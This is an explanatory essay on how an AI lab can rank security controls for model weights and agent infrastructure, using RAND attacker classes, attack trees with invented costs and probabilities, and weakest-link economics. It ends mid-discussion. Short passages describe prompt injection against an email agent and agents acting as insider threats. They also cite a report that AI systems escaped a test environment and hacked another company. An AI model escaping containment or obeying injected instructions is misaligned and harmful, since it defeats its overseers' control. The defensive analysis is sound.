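# Setting priorities among AI lab security controls with attack trees and weakest-link economics

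## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

Security prioritisation means deciding which protections an organisation should install first when it cannot afford all of them at once. At an AI lab, a company that trains advanced AI models, this decision depends mainly on two assets, the model weights and the computer systems that AI agents run on. Two tools from the study of computer security can help. An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into alternative routes and the steps each route requires. Weakest-link economics studies defences that are only as strong as their least protected part, and where to spend money on them.

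### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Running the model means feeding a request through them, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

Most of the expense of an AI model is in training it, and a thief who steals the trained weights pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. At that price, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than ten trillion words of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be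 able to infer it from the weights.

A lab can't invalidate stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The file keeps working on any suitable computers, the thief can duplicate it without loss, and once copies circulate nobody can collect them all. The original stays where it was, so the lab may not notice the theft.

A thief who copies the weights leaves many of the developer's safeguards behind too. Filters that screen requests and answers, logs of who asked for what, and the power to close an abusive account all depend on the developer's servers. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A thief can try to undo that training. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that the holder of a weight file can fine-tune the model (train it further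 on new examples) without doing their own research. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that the thief could share the altered model with others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, compare the resulting risks to those of a model whose weights the developer has published, except that a stolen model may lack all the mitigations a developer would prepare before publishing.

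A lab can't lock its model weights away, where they would be easier to guard, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. RAND counts five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the lab's own use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. A frontier model fills terabytes, though, so a lab has a fair chance of spotting or slowing an unauthorised transfer. Research know-how lacks this advantage because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it is found in documents, conversations and people's memories as well as in code.

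### Systems that run AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as running code, reading files, and sending messages. Agent infrastructure is the set of systems through which agents run and act, including the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that contain them, the credentials they log in with, and the internal services and networks they can reach.

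This infrastructure is an asset because of the access it provides. An attacker who takes over an agent can reach whatever the agent can, and can sometimes take it over without breaking into anything. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In its example, a stranger's email contains hidden text telling an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The damage depends heavily on the agent's environment. The injected text may achieve little in a tight sandbox with few tools, but it could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

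Agents can also do harm without an outside attacker. The Forum warns that agents working inside an organisation can pose insider threats, and Gekker and colleagues include the possibility that agents act against the infrastructure that hosts them. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported OpenAI's account that its AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. A sandbox therefore has to contain the agent as well as keep intruders out. Where agents work close to the weights, weak agent infrastructure also gives a thief another way to reach the weights.

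### Basic and sophisticated controls

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. A basic control is a well-understood measure that one would expect any organisation to have. Examples are:

- phishing-resistant login, which a fake website cannot trick a user into giving away, often by means of a physical security key;
- patching, or the prompt installation of fixes for known software flaws;
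- least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its work requires.

A sophisticated control is a specialised or costly measure aimed at capable attackers. Examples are:

- confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running;
- a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights, so that copying terabytes would take too long (a form of egress limit);
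- a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, which RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines with strict partitioning and mathematically verified protocols.

A "basic" security measure is one that people understand well, though it may still be expensive or hard to carry out. Patching one computer is easy, but a company that patches 99 percent of its 5,000 computers still has 50 unpatched ones, and an attacker may need only one. According to RAND, the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available.

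Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND write that the fundamentals impose a "minimal operational burden", which is fair for many of the measures taken singly. RAND's 2024 report sets a harder standard, under which a lab applies the fundamentals comprehensively and leaves no blind spots. By that standard, a cheap measure can be harder to finish than an expensive one. A data diode is expensive but sits at one known point in the network, whereas strong login has to cover every account, including forgotten ones.

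### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the attacker definitions as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Its last column gives the matching security level and a typical feature of the protections RAND assigns to it.

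| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: standard commercial security products and cloud platforms |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: the fundamentals, applied everywhere |
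| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: few people and programs able to touch the weights; two independent security layers |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: critical protections in hardware; four independent layers |
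| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations such states rank highest | SL5: extreme isolation of stored weights; eight independent layers |

The largest budget is a million times the smallest, and each covers a single operation. A state that already owns the tools and the listening posts pays much less for its next attack than a newcomer would. The top nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a defence that would probably survive one may not survive a steady series of them.

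Insiders are in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though many of the necessary measures differ. As a result, the SL2 threat model leaves insiders out, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks a lab at that level faces.

RAND's definitions offer less assurance at higher security levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching class of attacker, or most of its operations, whereas for SL5 the claim need only be plausible. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on buildings, hardware and other items with long lead times, arguing that labs must start on them now to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

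The levels draw on interviews with about thirty specialists and on published evidence of past attacks. The specialists largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore a more reliable standard than the upper ones.

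### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since, as of early December 2026.

RAND nevertheless counts one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is a documented case of an outsider breaking into a lab to copy weights, so both are consistent with the finding of no confirmed theft.

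The lack of publicly known model thefts is weak reassurance. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Without known cases, labs also can't calculate how often such thefts succeed.

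Distillation, by contrast, is well documented. It means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so that the student picks up abilities of the teacher without anyone taking the teacher's weights. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from American models this way on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US House of Representatives by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, stresses that the student acquires the capabilities without the safeguards. The consequences thus resemble those of weight theft, but the defences differ. Securing the stored weights does not stop distillation, because a distiller can use the model's ordinary public service.

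### Why a lab has to rank its controls

Money and time limit how much a lab can do at once. RAND observes that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the delay was primarily to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

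Researchers will also tolerate only so much friction from security controls. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Friction can also make a control ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when agents ask people to approve their actions, some users click through without reading, so their approval provides no real oversight.

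Lists of good practice give labs little help in deciding which controls to put in place first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security sets out nearly thirty practices under six headings, from least privilege to bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), but does not say which to do first. Meserole observes that many important controls for frontier AI are foundational to all cybersecurity, which narrows the choice somewhat but still leaves a long list. RAND's levels give a rough order, but within a level, its experts agreed more about which measures belong there than about which contribute most to security.

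Even an explicit ranking depends on the criterion used. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to score priorities for the whole field of AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, while a shared library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. A framework for managing the risks of AI agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. These are priorities for governments and industry together, so a single lab could not adopt either list as its plan. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

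RAND points out that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If a less protected copy of the weights sits on a forgotten server, a thief can take that copy no matter how secure the main store is. The value of any one control therefore depends on which other routes of attack remain open.

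## Drawing an attack tree for stolen weights

A lab needs to see the attack routes together to know which remain open, and an attack tree puts them in one diagram. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the bottom contains single steps that someone can put a number on. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) traces attack trees back to fault trees, similar diagrams that engineers have used since the 1960s to study how systems fail.

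*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method with the example of a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any one of these is enough. Eavesdropping reveals the combination only if the owner says it aloud and the burglar overhears it.

Schneier also drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. The tree included attacks much easier than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim types. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but longer keys did nothing to stop these easier attacks. A lab weighing confidential computing against better login security similarly has to ask which one would block the easier attacks.

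### From the goal down to single steps

Drawing the tree starts with wording the goal. "Take a copy of the weights of the lab's most capable model" is usable because people can agree on whether an attacker has done it. Corrupting the weights and hijacking an agent to read customers' files are different goals that each need their own tree, though Schneier notes that trees can share branches. Distillation also falls outside the goal of copying the weights.

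The analyst draws the routes to the goal below it. The analyst marks each node as OR if the attacker needs only one of the branches below it, or as AND if the attacker needs all of them, and continues down each branch to the leaves, which are single steps.

How detailed to make the tree is a matter of judgement. In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for giving no guidance on how to split a goal. One workable rule is to stop splitting a step once somebody at the lab can estimate it as a whole, unless its parts would need different controls.

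Here is an invented example with three routes. All its numbers are invented too, and they give the attacker's cost in thousands of dollars.

- Take a copy of the weights (OR)
  - Remote route (AND)
    - Steal staff credentials: 50
    - Reach the weight store: 200
    - Move the data out: 250
  - Supplier route (AND)
    - Compromise a supplier: 600
    - Reach the weight store: 200
    - Move the data out: 250
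  - Insider route (AND)
    - Recruit someone with access: 1,500
    - Move the data out: 250

A real tree would be much larger. RAND's 2024 report distinguishes 38 attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A lab can check its tree against those 38 to find missing branches. The tree's leaf values would still be estimates, because Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of weights to base them on.

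Careless labels can make an attack tree wrong before any costs are calculated. In *Evil Twins*, Bossuat and Kordy (2017) describe a tree in which a student gets into a teacher's laptop by obtaining the username and password. The tree omits the step of getting into the laptop. A parent node's label only names its children and adds no work of its own, so a step missing from the children is also missing from the cost. Ending the remote route at the weight store would be the same mistake and would omit half of that route's cost.

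Oliveira and colleagues also point to a published tree with nodes labelled "Database" and "Workstation". These are objects rather than attacker actions, so nobody can say what they would cost an attacker. Starting every leaf with a verb avoids most of this trouble.

### Finding the cheapest route

The calculation runs from the leaves upwards. The attacker's cost at an AND node is the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. At an OR node, it is the lowest cost among the children, because the attacker needs only one route and will prefer the cheapest.

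- Remote route: 50 + 200 + 250 = 500
- Supplier route: 600 + 200 + 250 = 1,050
- Insider route: 1,500 + 250 = 1,750
- Root: the minimum of 500, 1,050 and 1,750 = 500

The theft therefore costs an attacker $500,000. The remote route is the binding route because it sets this cost, so making insiders harder to recruit would leave the root at $500,000. This assumes the attacker knows all three routes and what each would cost, and an attacker who knows less may pay more.

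The answer also depends on who is attacking. A professional with $10,000, the budget RAND gives its OC2 class, cannot afford any of the routes. A criminal syndicate with $1 million can afford the remote route but is $50,000 short of the cost of the supplier route. A state operation with $10 million can afford any one of them.

The leaf values can also change with the attacker. An employee who already has access doesn't need to recruit anyone, so the 1,500 for recruiting drops out and the insider route costs 250, half as much as the remote route. A lab that worries about its own staff should work through the tree again with leaf values for an insider.

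Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when this node-by-node calculation is sound. In their account a tree stands for a set of attacks, which they call an attack suite, and each attack is a collection of leaves. The invented tree stands for three attacks:

- {steal credentials, reach the store, move the data out}
- {compromise a supplier, reach the store, move the data out}
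- {recruit someone, move the data out}

The branching between the root and the leaves is only a way of organising these attacks. Two analysts can draw trees of different shapes and mean the same thing, and a sound calculation has to give both of them the same answer. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that it does so when the operation for AND distributes over the operation for OR, in the way that multiplication distributes over addition. For cost, the condition is

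x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

and it always holds. If two routes share a step that costs x, the attacker's lowest total is the same whether one adds x before or after choosing between them.

Some sensible measures fail this test, including the cost of blocking every route, which a lab would very much like to know. Blocking one route takes only the cheapest control on any of its steps, so AND becomes a minimum. Blocking all the routes means adding up the costs of those controls, so OR becomes a sum. Suppose the cheapest control on each route is the one that stops data from leaving. The invented tree would count the cost of that control three times, but a tree of the same three attacks that showed the shared step only once would count it once. A lab therefore can't work out its security budget by swapping the minimum and the sum in the attacker's calculation.

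### Probabilities and shared leaves

The cost calculation treats every step as certain to work once the attacker has paid for it. To allow for failure, the analyst gives each leaf a probability of success. These values are also invented:

- Steal staff credentials: 0.5
- Compromise a supplier: 0.1
- Recruit someone with access: 0.05
- Reach the weight store: 0.2
- Move the data out: 0.4

If the steps are independent, an AND node multiplies the probabilities of its children. An OR node fails only if every branch fails, so its probability is one minus the product of the branches' chances of failure. Treating the three routes as independent gives:

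- Remote route: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.040
- Supplier route: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008
- Insider route: 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020
- Root: 1 − (0.960 × 0.992 × 0.980) = 0.067, or 6.7 percent

The insider and supplier routes have changed places. The insider route costs the most, but it is two and a half times as likely to work as the supplier route because it skips the step of reaching the store.

The figure of 6.7 percent is too high, because the routes are not independent. All three end with moving the data out, and two of them go through the weight store. If the data can't leave, every route fails at once. A step that several routes depend on is a shared leaf, and the correct calculation counts each shared leaf only once:

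- Steal credentials or compromise a supplier: 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55
- Then reach the weight store: 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11
- Or recruit someone with access: 1 − (0.89 × 0.95) = 0.1545
- Then move the data out: 0.1545 × 0.4 = 0.0618, or 6.2 percent

This amounts to redrawing the tree so that each leaf appears once. The redrawn tree represents the same three attacks, and the cheapest still costs 500, but the probability at the root has changed. The rules for probability therefore fail Mauw and Oostdijk's test.

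A little algebra shows where the error comes from. Suppose two routes begin with steps of probability *a* and *b* and end with the same step, of probability *m*. The correct probability that at least one route works is

m(a + b − ab)

Treating the routes as independent gives

ma + mb − m²ab

which is too large by m(1 − m)ab. The independent version gives some weight to cases in which the final step fails on one route and succeeds on the other. With a single shared step, those cases cannot occur.

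Half a percentage point hardly matters when the leaf values are rough guesses, but the error grows if the early steps are easy. If every probability except that of moving the data out rises to 0.9, the calculation that assumes independence gives 71 percent. That is impossible, because every theft requires moving the data out, which works only 40 percent of the time. The correct figure is just under 40 percent.

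Redrawing by hand is practical with five leaves, but larger trees need software. One standard tool is the binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each leaf comes up at most once on any path. For the invented tree, the first question could be whether the data gets out. If it doesn't, the theft has failed. If it does, the next question is whether the attacker has recruited an insider. The computer adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in theft. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Decision diagrams can grow exponentially for the same reason, though they tend to stay compact in practice.

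Shared leaves can also distort costs when one appears twice within the same attack. This doesn't happen in the invented tree, because each route contains a shared leaf only once and the attacker needs only one route. In Kordy and Wideł's example of stealing from a bank account, one phishing campaign yields both the username and the password, but the tree has phishing under each of them, so the simple calculation counts its cost twice. The online route then comes to 210, and the cheapest attack appears to be at the cash machine, for 165. With phishing counted once, the online route costs 140 and is the cheapest, so an analyst who trusted the simple calculation would have defended the wrong route.

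Software can't determine whether two leaves with the same label are one event. In Kordy and Wideł's example, an intruder cuts off a building's power once, with many effects, but goes through a door twice, on the way in and on the way out. The same choice arises with stolen weights. The 6.7 percent figure would be correct if an attacker ran three separate operations with independent attempts at every step, but attempts against the same defences are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who tries only the best route, and tries it once, succeeds 4 percent of the time.

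The figures of 4, 6.2 and 6.7 percent are answers to different questions about the same tree. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) ask analysts to specify the question fully before they calculate anything.

### Adding the defender's moves

A plain attack tree has no nodes for the lab's own measures, which appear only as higher costs or lower probabilities at the leaves. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds nodes for the defender. An attack step can have a countermeasure under it, that countermeasure can have an attack under it that defeats it, and so on.

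Their example is a data centre. Attackers guess passwords from a list of dictionary words, so the centre requires strong passwords. Employees then write these down or reuse them elsewhere. A security guard protects the building but carries the keys to every room, which makes the guard a target for bribery and theft.

In the weights tree, a lab could attach phishing-resistant login to the step of stealing credentials, and below that the attacker's likely response, such as persuading the help desk to reset an employee's account. The diagram then records why each control is there, which is useful when someone asks years later whether an expensive one is still necessary. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes ADTool, a free program that calculates cost, time, probability and other measures on such trees.

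The results call for some caution, because a control can count as perfect if nobody has drawn its weaknesses. In the bank example, Kordy and Wideł give the defender's measures an infinite cost, so an attacker can get past one only if the tree also contains a way to defeat it. The tree contains no way to defeat strong passwords, so guessing the password drops out of the calculation. An attacker can defeat text-message authentication by stealing the phone, so that control adds only 60 to the attacker's cost. For most real controls, raising the cost of a leaf or lowering its probability is more accurate than treating the leaf as closed.

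### Order, timing and detection

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately ignore the order of the steps. An attacker has to reach the weights before moving them, but the order doesn't affect the total cost as long as the costs of the steps add up. Order does affect the total time, because steps done in sequence take the sum of their durations, while steps done in parallel take only as long as the slowest.

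Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues represent order with a sequential AND node, whose children must succeed from left to right. In 2022 they left open how to calculate efficiently when a tree has both sequential nodes and shared leaves, as a timed version of the weights tree would.

A lab may notice a thief copying terabytes and cut the connection halfway through, and the invented tree has no leaf for that. Its 0.4 for moving the data out therefore has to mean the chance of getting the whole file out before the lab reacts, and whoever estimates the number needs to know this. An alarm on one route also affects the others, because a lab that catches an attempt will probably watch the other routes more closely.

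### Routes that nobody thought of

Missing routes are more serious because the calculations don't reveal them. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) warns that an incomplete tree may give inaccurate costs and probabilities. Adding a branch under the root can lower the cost of the cheapest attack or raise the chance of a successful theft, but it can never do the reverse. A tree that omits whole routes therefore makes the lab look safer than it is, unless the omissions happen not to affect the result. The invented tree omits one such route, through a hijacked AI agent that can reach the weight store.

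In the experiments in *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), participants who inspected designs by hand overlooked about half of the flaws, though about 93 percent of the flaws they reported were real. If a second team also found half, and its misses were unrelated to the first team's, the two together would find about three quarters. In practice, both teams would probably miss some of the same obscure flaws, so the gain would be smaller.

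The number of entries is a poor guide to how complete an analysis is. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in the car industry that used different methods. One team documented 27 threats and the other 13, but 15 of the 27 had too little detail to judge, which left 12 correct threats against the other team's 13.

Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Having a second team draw its own tree without seeing the first is a stronger check, since people who read a finished tree are likely to think of attacks that fit its existing branches.

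A second search for software flaws can find some that the first missed. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of 24 AI model configurations over code twice. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws, counted by root cause, and the best configuration found 160. An average run found only 68 to 91 percent of what the same model found over two runs. A flaw in code is not a route to the weights, but the result is a good reason to search for routes more than once.

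Bossuat and Kordy name combining branches drawn by different experts as a common source of repeated labels, so a lab that merges two trees has to decide again which leaves are shared.

A language model can draft an extra attack tree with little effort. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws attack trees from a program's source code. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the system produced about 240 attack steps per application. A panel of AI raters scored its threats, trees and suggested fixes between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Leo and colleagues still call for expert review before anyone relies on the output. The system also assigns each step a probability, but it starts from preset values that depend partly on the step's position in the tree, so the probabilities are not evidence of how often real attacks succeed.

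*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared a generated threat model with a hidden list of 11 threats. The threat model covered five of them well and the other six partly. That is good enough for a first draft to compare with a human team's tree.

An attack graph starts from the positions an attacker might hold, rather than from the attacker's goal, and maps every move that the network, its software flaws and its access rights allow. A computer can then search for any chain of moves that ends at the weights. The graph preserves the order of events, and the search can find routes that no analyst imagined, such as through an old test account that still has access to the weight store.

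A generated graph depends on the lab's records, though, so it omits any server missing from the inventory. A graph of the network also won't show that someone could bribe an engineer. Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* that building such models by hand is tedious, especially for large enterprises. A lab can draw the upper levels of the tree by hand, including the routes that depend on people, and generate a graph for the network. The cheapest path through the graph then gives a value for the leaf "reach the weight store".

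## Telling weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort defences apart

An attack tree shows which steps an attacker needs. To decide where the next dollar should go, a lab also has to know how separate defensive efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities in 1983, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. If two people or teams put in efforts *x* and *y*, the protection they get is:

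- Weakest link: min(*x*, *y*), the smaller effort
- Best shot: max(*x*, *y*), the larger effort
- Total effort: *x* + *y*, the sum

Varian illustrates the three cases with a walled city. If a single wall gets stronger with the labour put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the attackers come over at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

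A lab that keeps full copies of its weights in three places has a weakest link, because a thief needs only one of them.

Two caps on outgoing data, one after the other, are a best-shot defence because only the tighter cap limits how fast the weights can leave. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the caps allow 10 and 50 gigabytes a day. The theft takes 200 days, and tightening the looser cap to 20 gigabytes a day would not make it take longer.

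Code review is closer to total effort, because each hour anyone spends looking for flaws in shared code adds to the chance of finding one. Monitoring is similar when several analysts work through the same queue of alerts.

But one person's extra effort can change how much others do. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model for finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. Outside researchers, who sell their findings through bug bounties, then reported about half as many flaws in the code of the companies with access and more in other companies' code. A company that adds reviewers therefore can't count on outsiders to keep looking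 as hard.

Patching can involve more than one type of defence. Writing the patch is a total-effort task, since any engineer's work brings it closer. Installing it is a weakest-link task if the attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If the attacker has to take over most of the machines to get anything useful, the average level of patching matters more.

### Reading the tree from the defender's side

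An OR node in an attack tree is a weakest link for the defender. The attacker can choose the cheapest branch, so defensive work raises the attacker's cost only if it is on that branch, and only until another branch becomes the cheapest.

An AND node is harder to classify. Making any step $100,000 more expensive adds $100,000 to the cost of the route, as in total effort. But when one step is difficult enough to stop the attacker by itself, the node is close to best shot.

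Engineers make the same distinction with the terms "series" and "parallel", which are easy to mix up. A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if at least one does. A weakest-link defence is therefore a series system, even though the diagram shows the attacker's routes into it side by side.

*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models an attacker and a defender who each choose where to spend effort. In a series system, the attacker can switch to any component, while the defender has to cover them all. In a parallel system, the positions are reversed. Even with the advantage in a series system, an attacker whose costs are high enough may give up.

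### Layers that fail together

Suppose a lab has three layers of defence and each stops 90 percent of attacks. If the layers were a pure best shot, three equal layers would be no better than one, and 10 percent of attacks would get through. If they fail independently of each other, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Independent layers thus protect much better than the maximum implies. They behave like a total-effort defence, because each one removes 90 percent of the attacks the others let through. The maximum is the right formula only if any attacker who can beat the strongest layer can also beat all the others.

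Most real layers are somewhere between these extremes, and a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several controls at once, can push them a long way towards the bad end. Suppose that 5 percent of the time some fault disables all three layers, and that they are independent otherwise:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.051, or about 5.1 percent

That is fifty times as many successful attacks as there would be if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer exposed to the same fault would lower the figure only to 5.0 percent, while halving the time the fault is present would lower it to 2.6 percent without a new layer.

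A common cause could be an administrator account that can switch off all three layers, or a login service they all rely on. Spare equipment can have the same problem. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) warn managers in *Secure or Insure?* that replicated systems, and standby systems that take over when the main one fails, should probably not count as independent.

Hausken's model assumes independent components, so it first merges any parts that depend heavily on each other into one larger component, and continues until the remaining components are roughly independent. By that rule, three controls that one stolen administrator password can disable should count as a single control. A lab should merge its controls this way before it counts its layers against RAND's security levels.

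Using different software in different layers removes some common causes of failure. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), a companion paper by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, notes that attackers can easily repeat an attack on systems that run the same software. It also cites malware that works on both Windows and Linux, and malware that carries several exploits at once, so buying from two vendors does not make two layers independent.

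### Many entrances

Weak links add up in a way that the minimum hides. Suppose a system has twenty entry points, and each has a 99 percent chance of withstanding an attacker who tries them all. If they fail independently, the chance of a breach is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18 percent

A pure minimum would give 1 percent, which is correct for an attacker who gets only one try. The table shows what different improvements would do against an attacker who tries every entrance.

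| Change | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Make one entry point perfect | 17.4% |
| Close five entry points | 14.0% |
| Halve the failure rate of all twenty | 9.5% |

Perfecting one entrance barely helps because nineteen others remain. It helps much more when that entrance is far weaker than the rest. If one is 80 percent safe and the others are 99 percent safe, the chance of a breach is 34 percent, and raising the weak one to 99 percent nearly halves it. A lab should therefore look for unusually weak entrances first. Once the entrances are about equally strong, it gains more from measures that cover all of them or reduce their number.

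Hoepman objects to this way of thinking in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, arguing that properly designed secure systems are never chains. An aeroplane can land after losing an engine, and a suspension bridge does not fall when one screw breaks. A burglar who gets past the weakest lock in a house still has to deal with the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and antivirus software.

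In attack-tree terms, Hoepman has placed an AND above the OR, since the intruder must get through any one entrance and also beat the alarm. If an alarm stops 90 percent of intruders whichever of the twenty entrances they use, the chance of a successful attack falls from 18 percent to 1.8 percent.

The objection holds only if every route passes the second layer, which is an easy condition to break. Suppose one of the twenty entrances, perhaps an old server that nobody monitors, bypasses the alarm. If that entrance is as strong as the others, the chance of a successful attack rises to 2.7 percent. If it is also the entrance that is only 80 percent safe, the chance rises to 21 percent, which is worse than twenty sound entrances with no alarm.

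The second layer also has to act in time. Hoepman gives the example of an electronic purse, a smart card that stores money. The operator may not notice a tampered card at first, but can detect the fraud in transaction logs and tell card readers to reject the card, which keeps the damage small. A lab can likewise revoke a stolen agent credential, but it cannot revoke stolen weights, so logging that uncovers a theft a week later is a useful second layer for agent infrastructure but a poor one for weights.

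The arrangement of layers matters too. Suppose a lab has two rings of defence with ten gates each, and each gate stops 90 percent of intruders. If an intruder who gets through any outer gate can then try every inner gate, each ring fails 65 percent of the time and both fail 42 percent of the time. If the same gates are arranged so that each outer gate leads only to its own inner gate, the chance of getting through both gates at a given point is 1 percent, and the chance of a breach anywhere is about 10 percent. Hausken finds more generally that a defender does better with a backup for each component than with a backup of the whole chain. This is an argument for dividing a lab's internal network into compartments.

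### When several owners share a defence

So far one lab has controlled every part of the defence. In practice a research team, a product team and a cloud supplier may each control a part, and they don't lose equally from a theft. Varian models each of them as choosing an effort *x* to maximise

P(F)v − cx

Here F is the combined effort under one of the three formulas, P(F) is the probability that the system stays secure, v is what security is worth to that owner, and c is the cost of a unit of effort.

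To put numbers in, suppose security is worth 10 to a lab and 5 to its supplier, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. Let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that the probability of theft is e^(−F) and each extra unit of effort cuts it by 63 percent. An owner acting alone continues until the next bit of effort is worth exactly what it costs:

v × e^(−F) = 1, so the probability of theft is 1/v

Left to itself, the lab would stop at a theft probability of 10 percent, after 2.30 units of effort. The supplier would stop at 20 percent, after 1.61 units.

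In a total-effort defence, such as a joint review of shared code, the lab does all the work. Once it has reduced the risk to 10 percent, more effort would benefit the supplier by only 0.5 per unit, at a cost of 1. The supplier therefore free rides, enjoying the protection without contributing. The lab also stops too early, because it ignores the supplier's losses. A single owner with the combined 15 at stake would reduce the risk to 1/15, or 6.7 percent.

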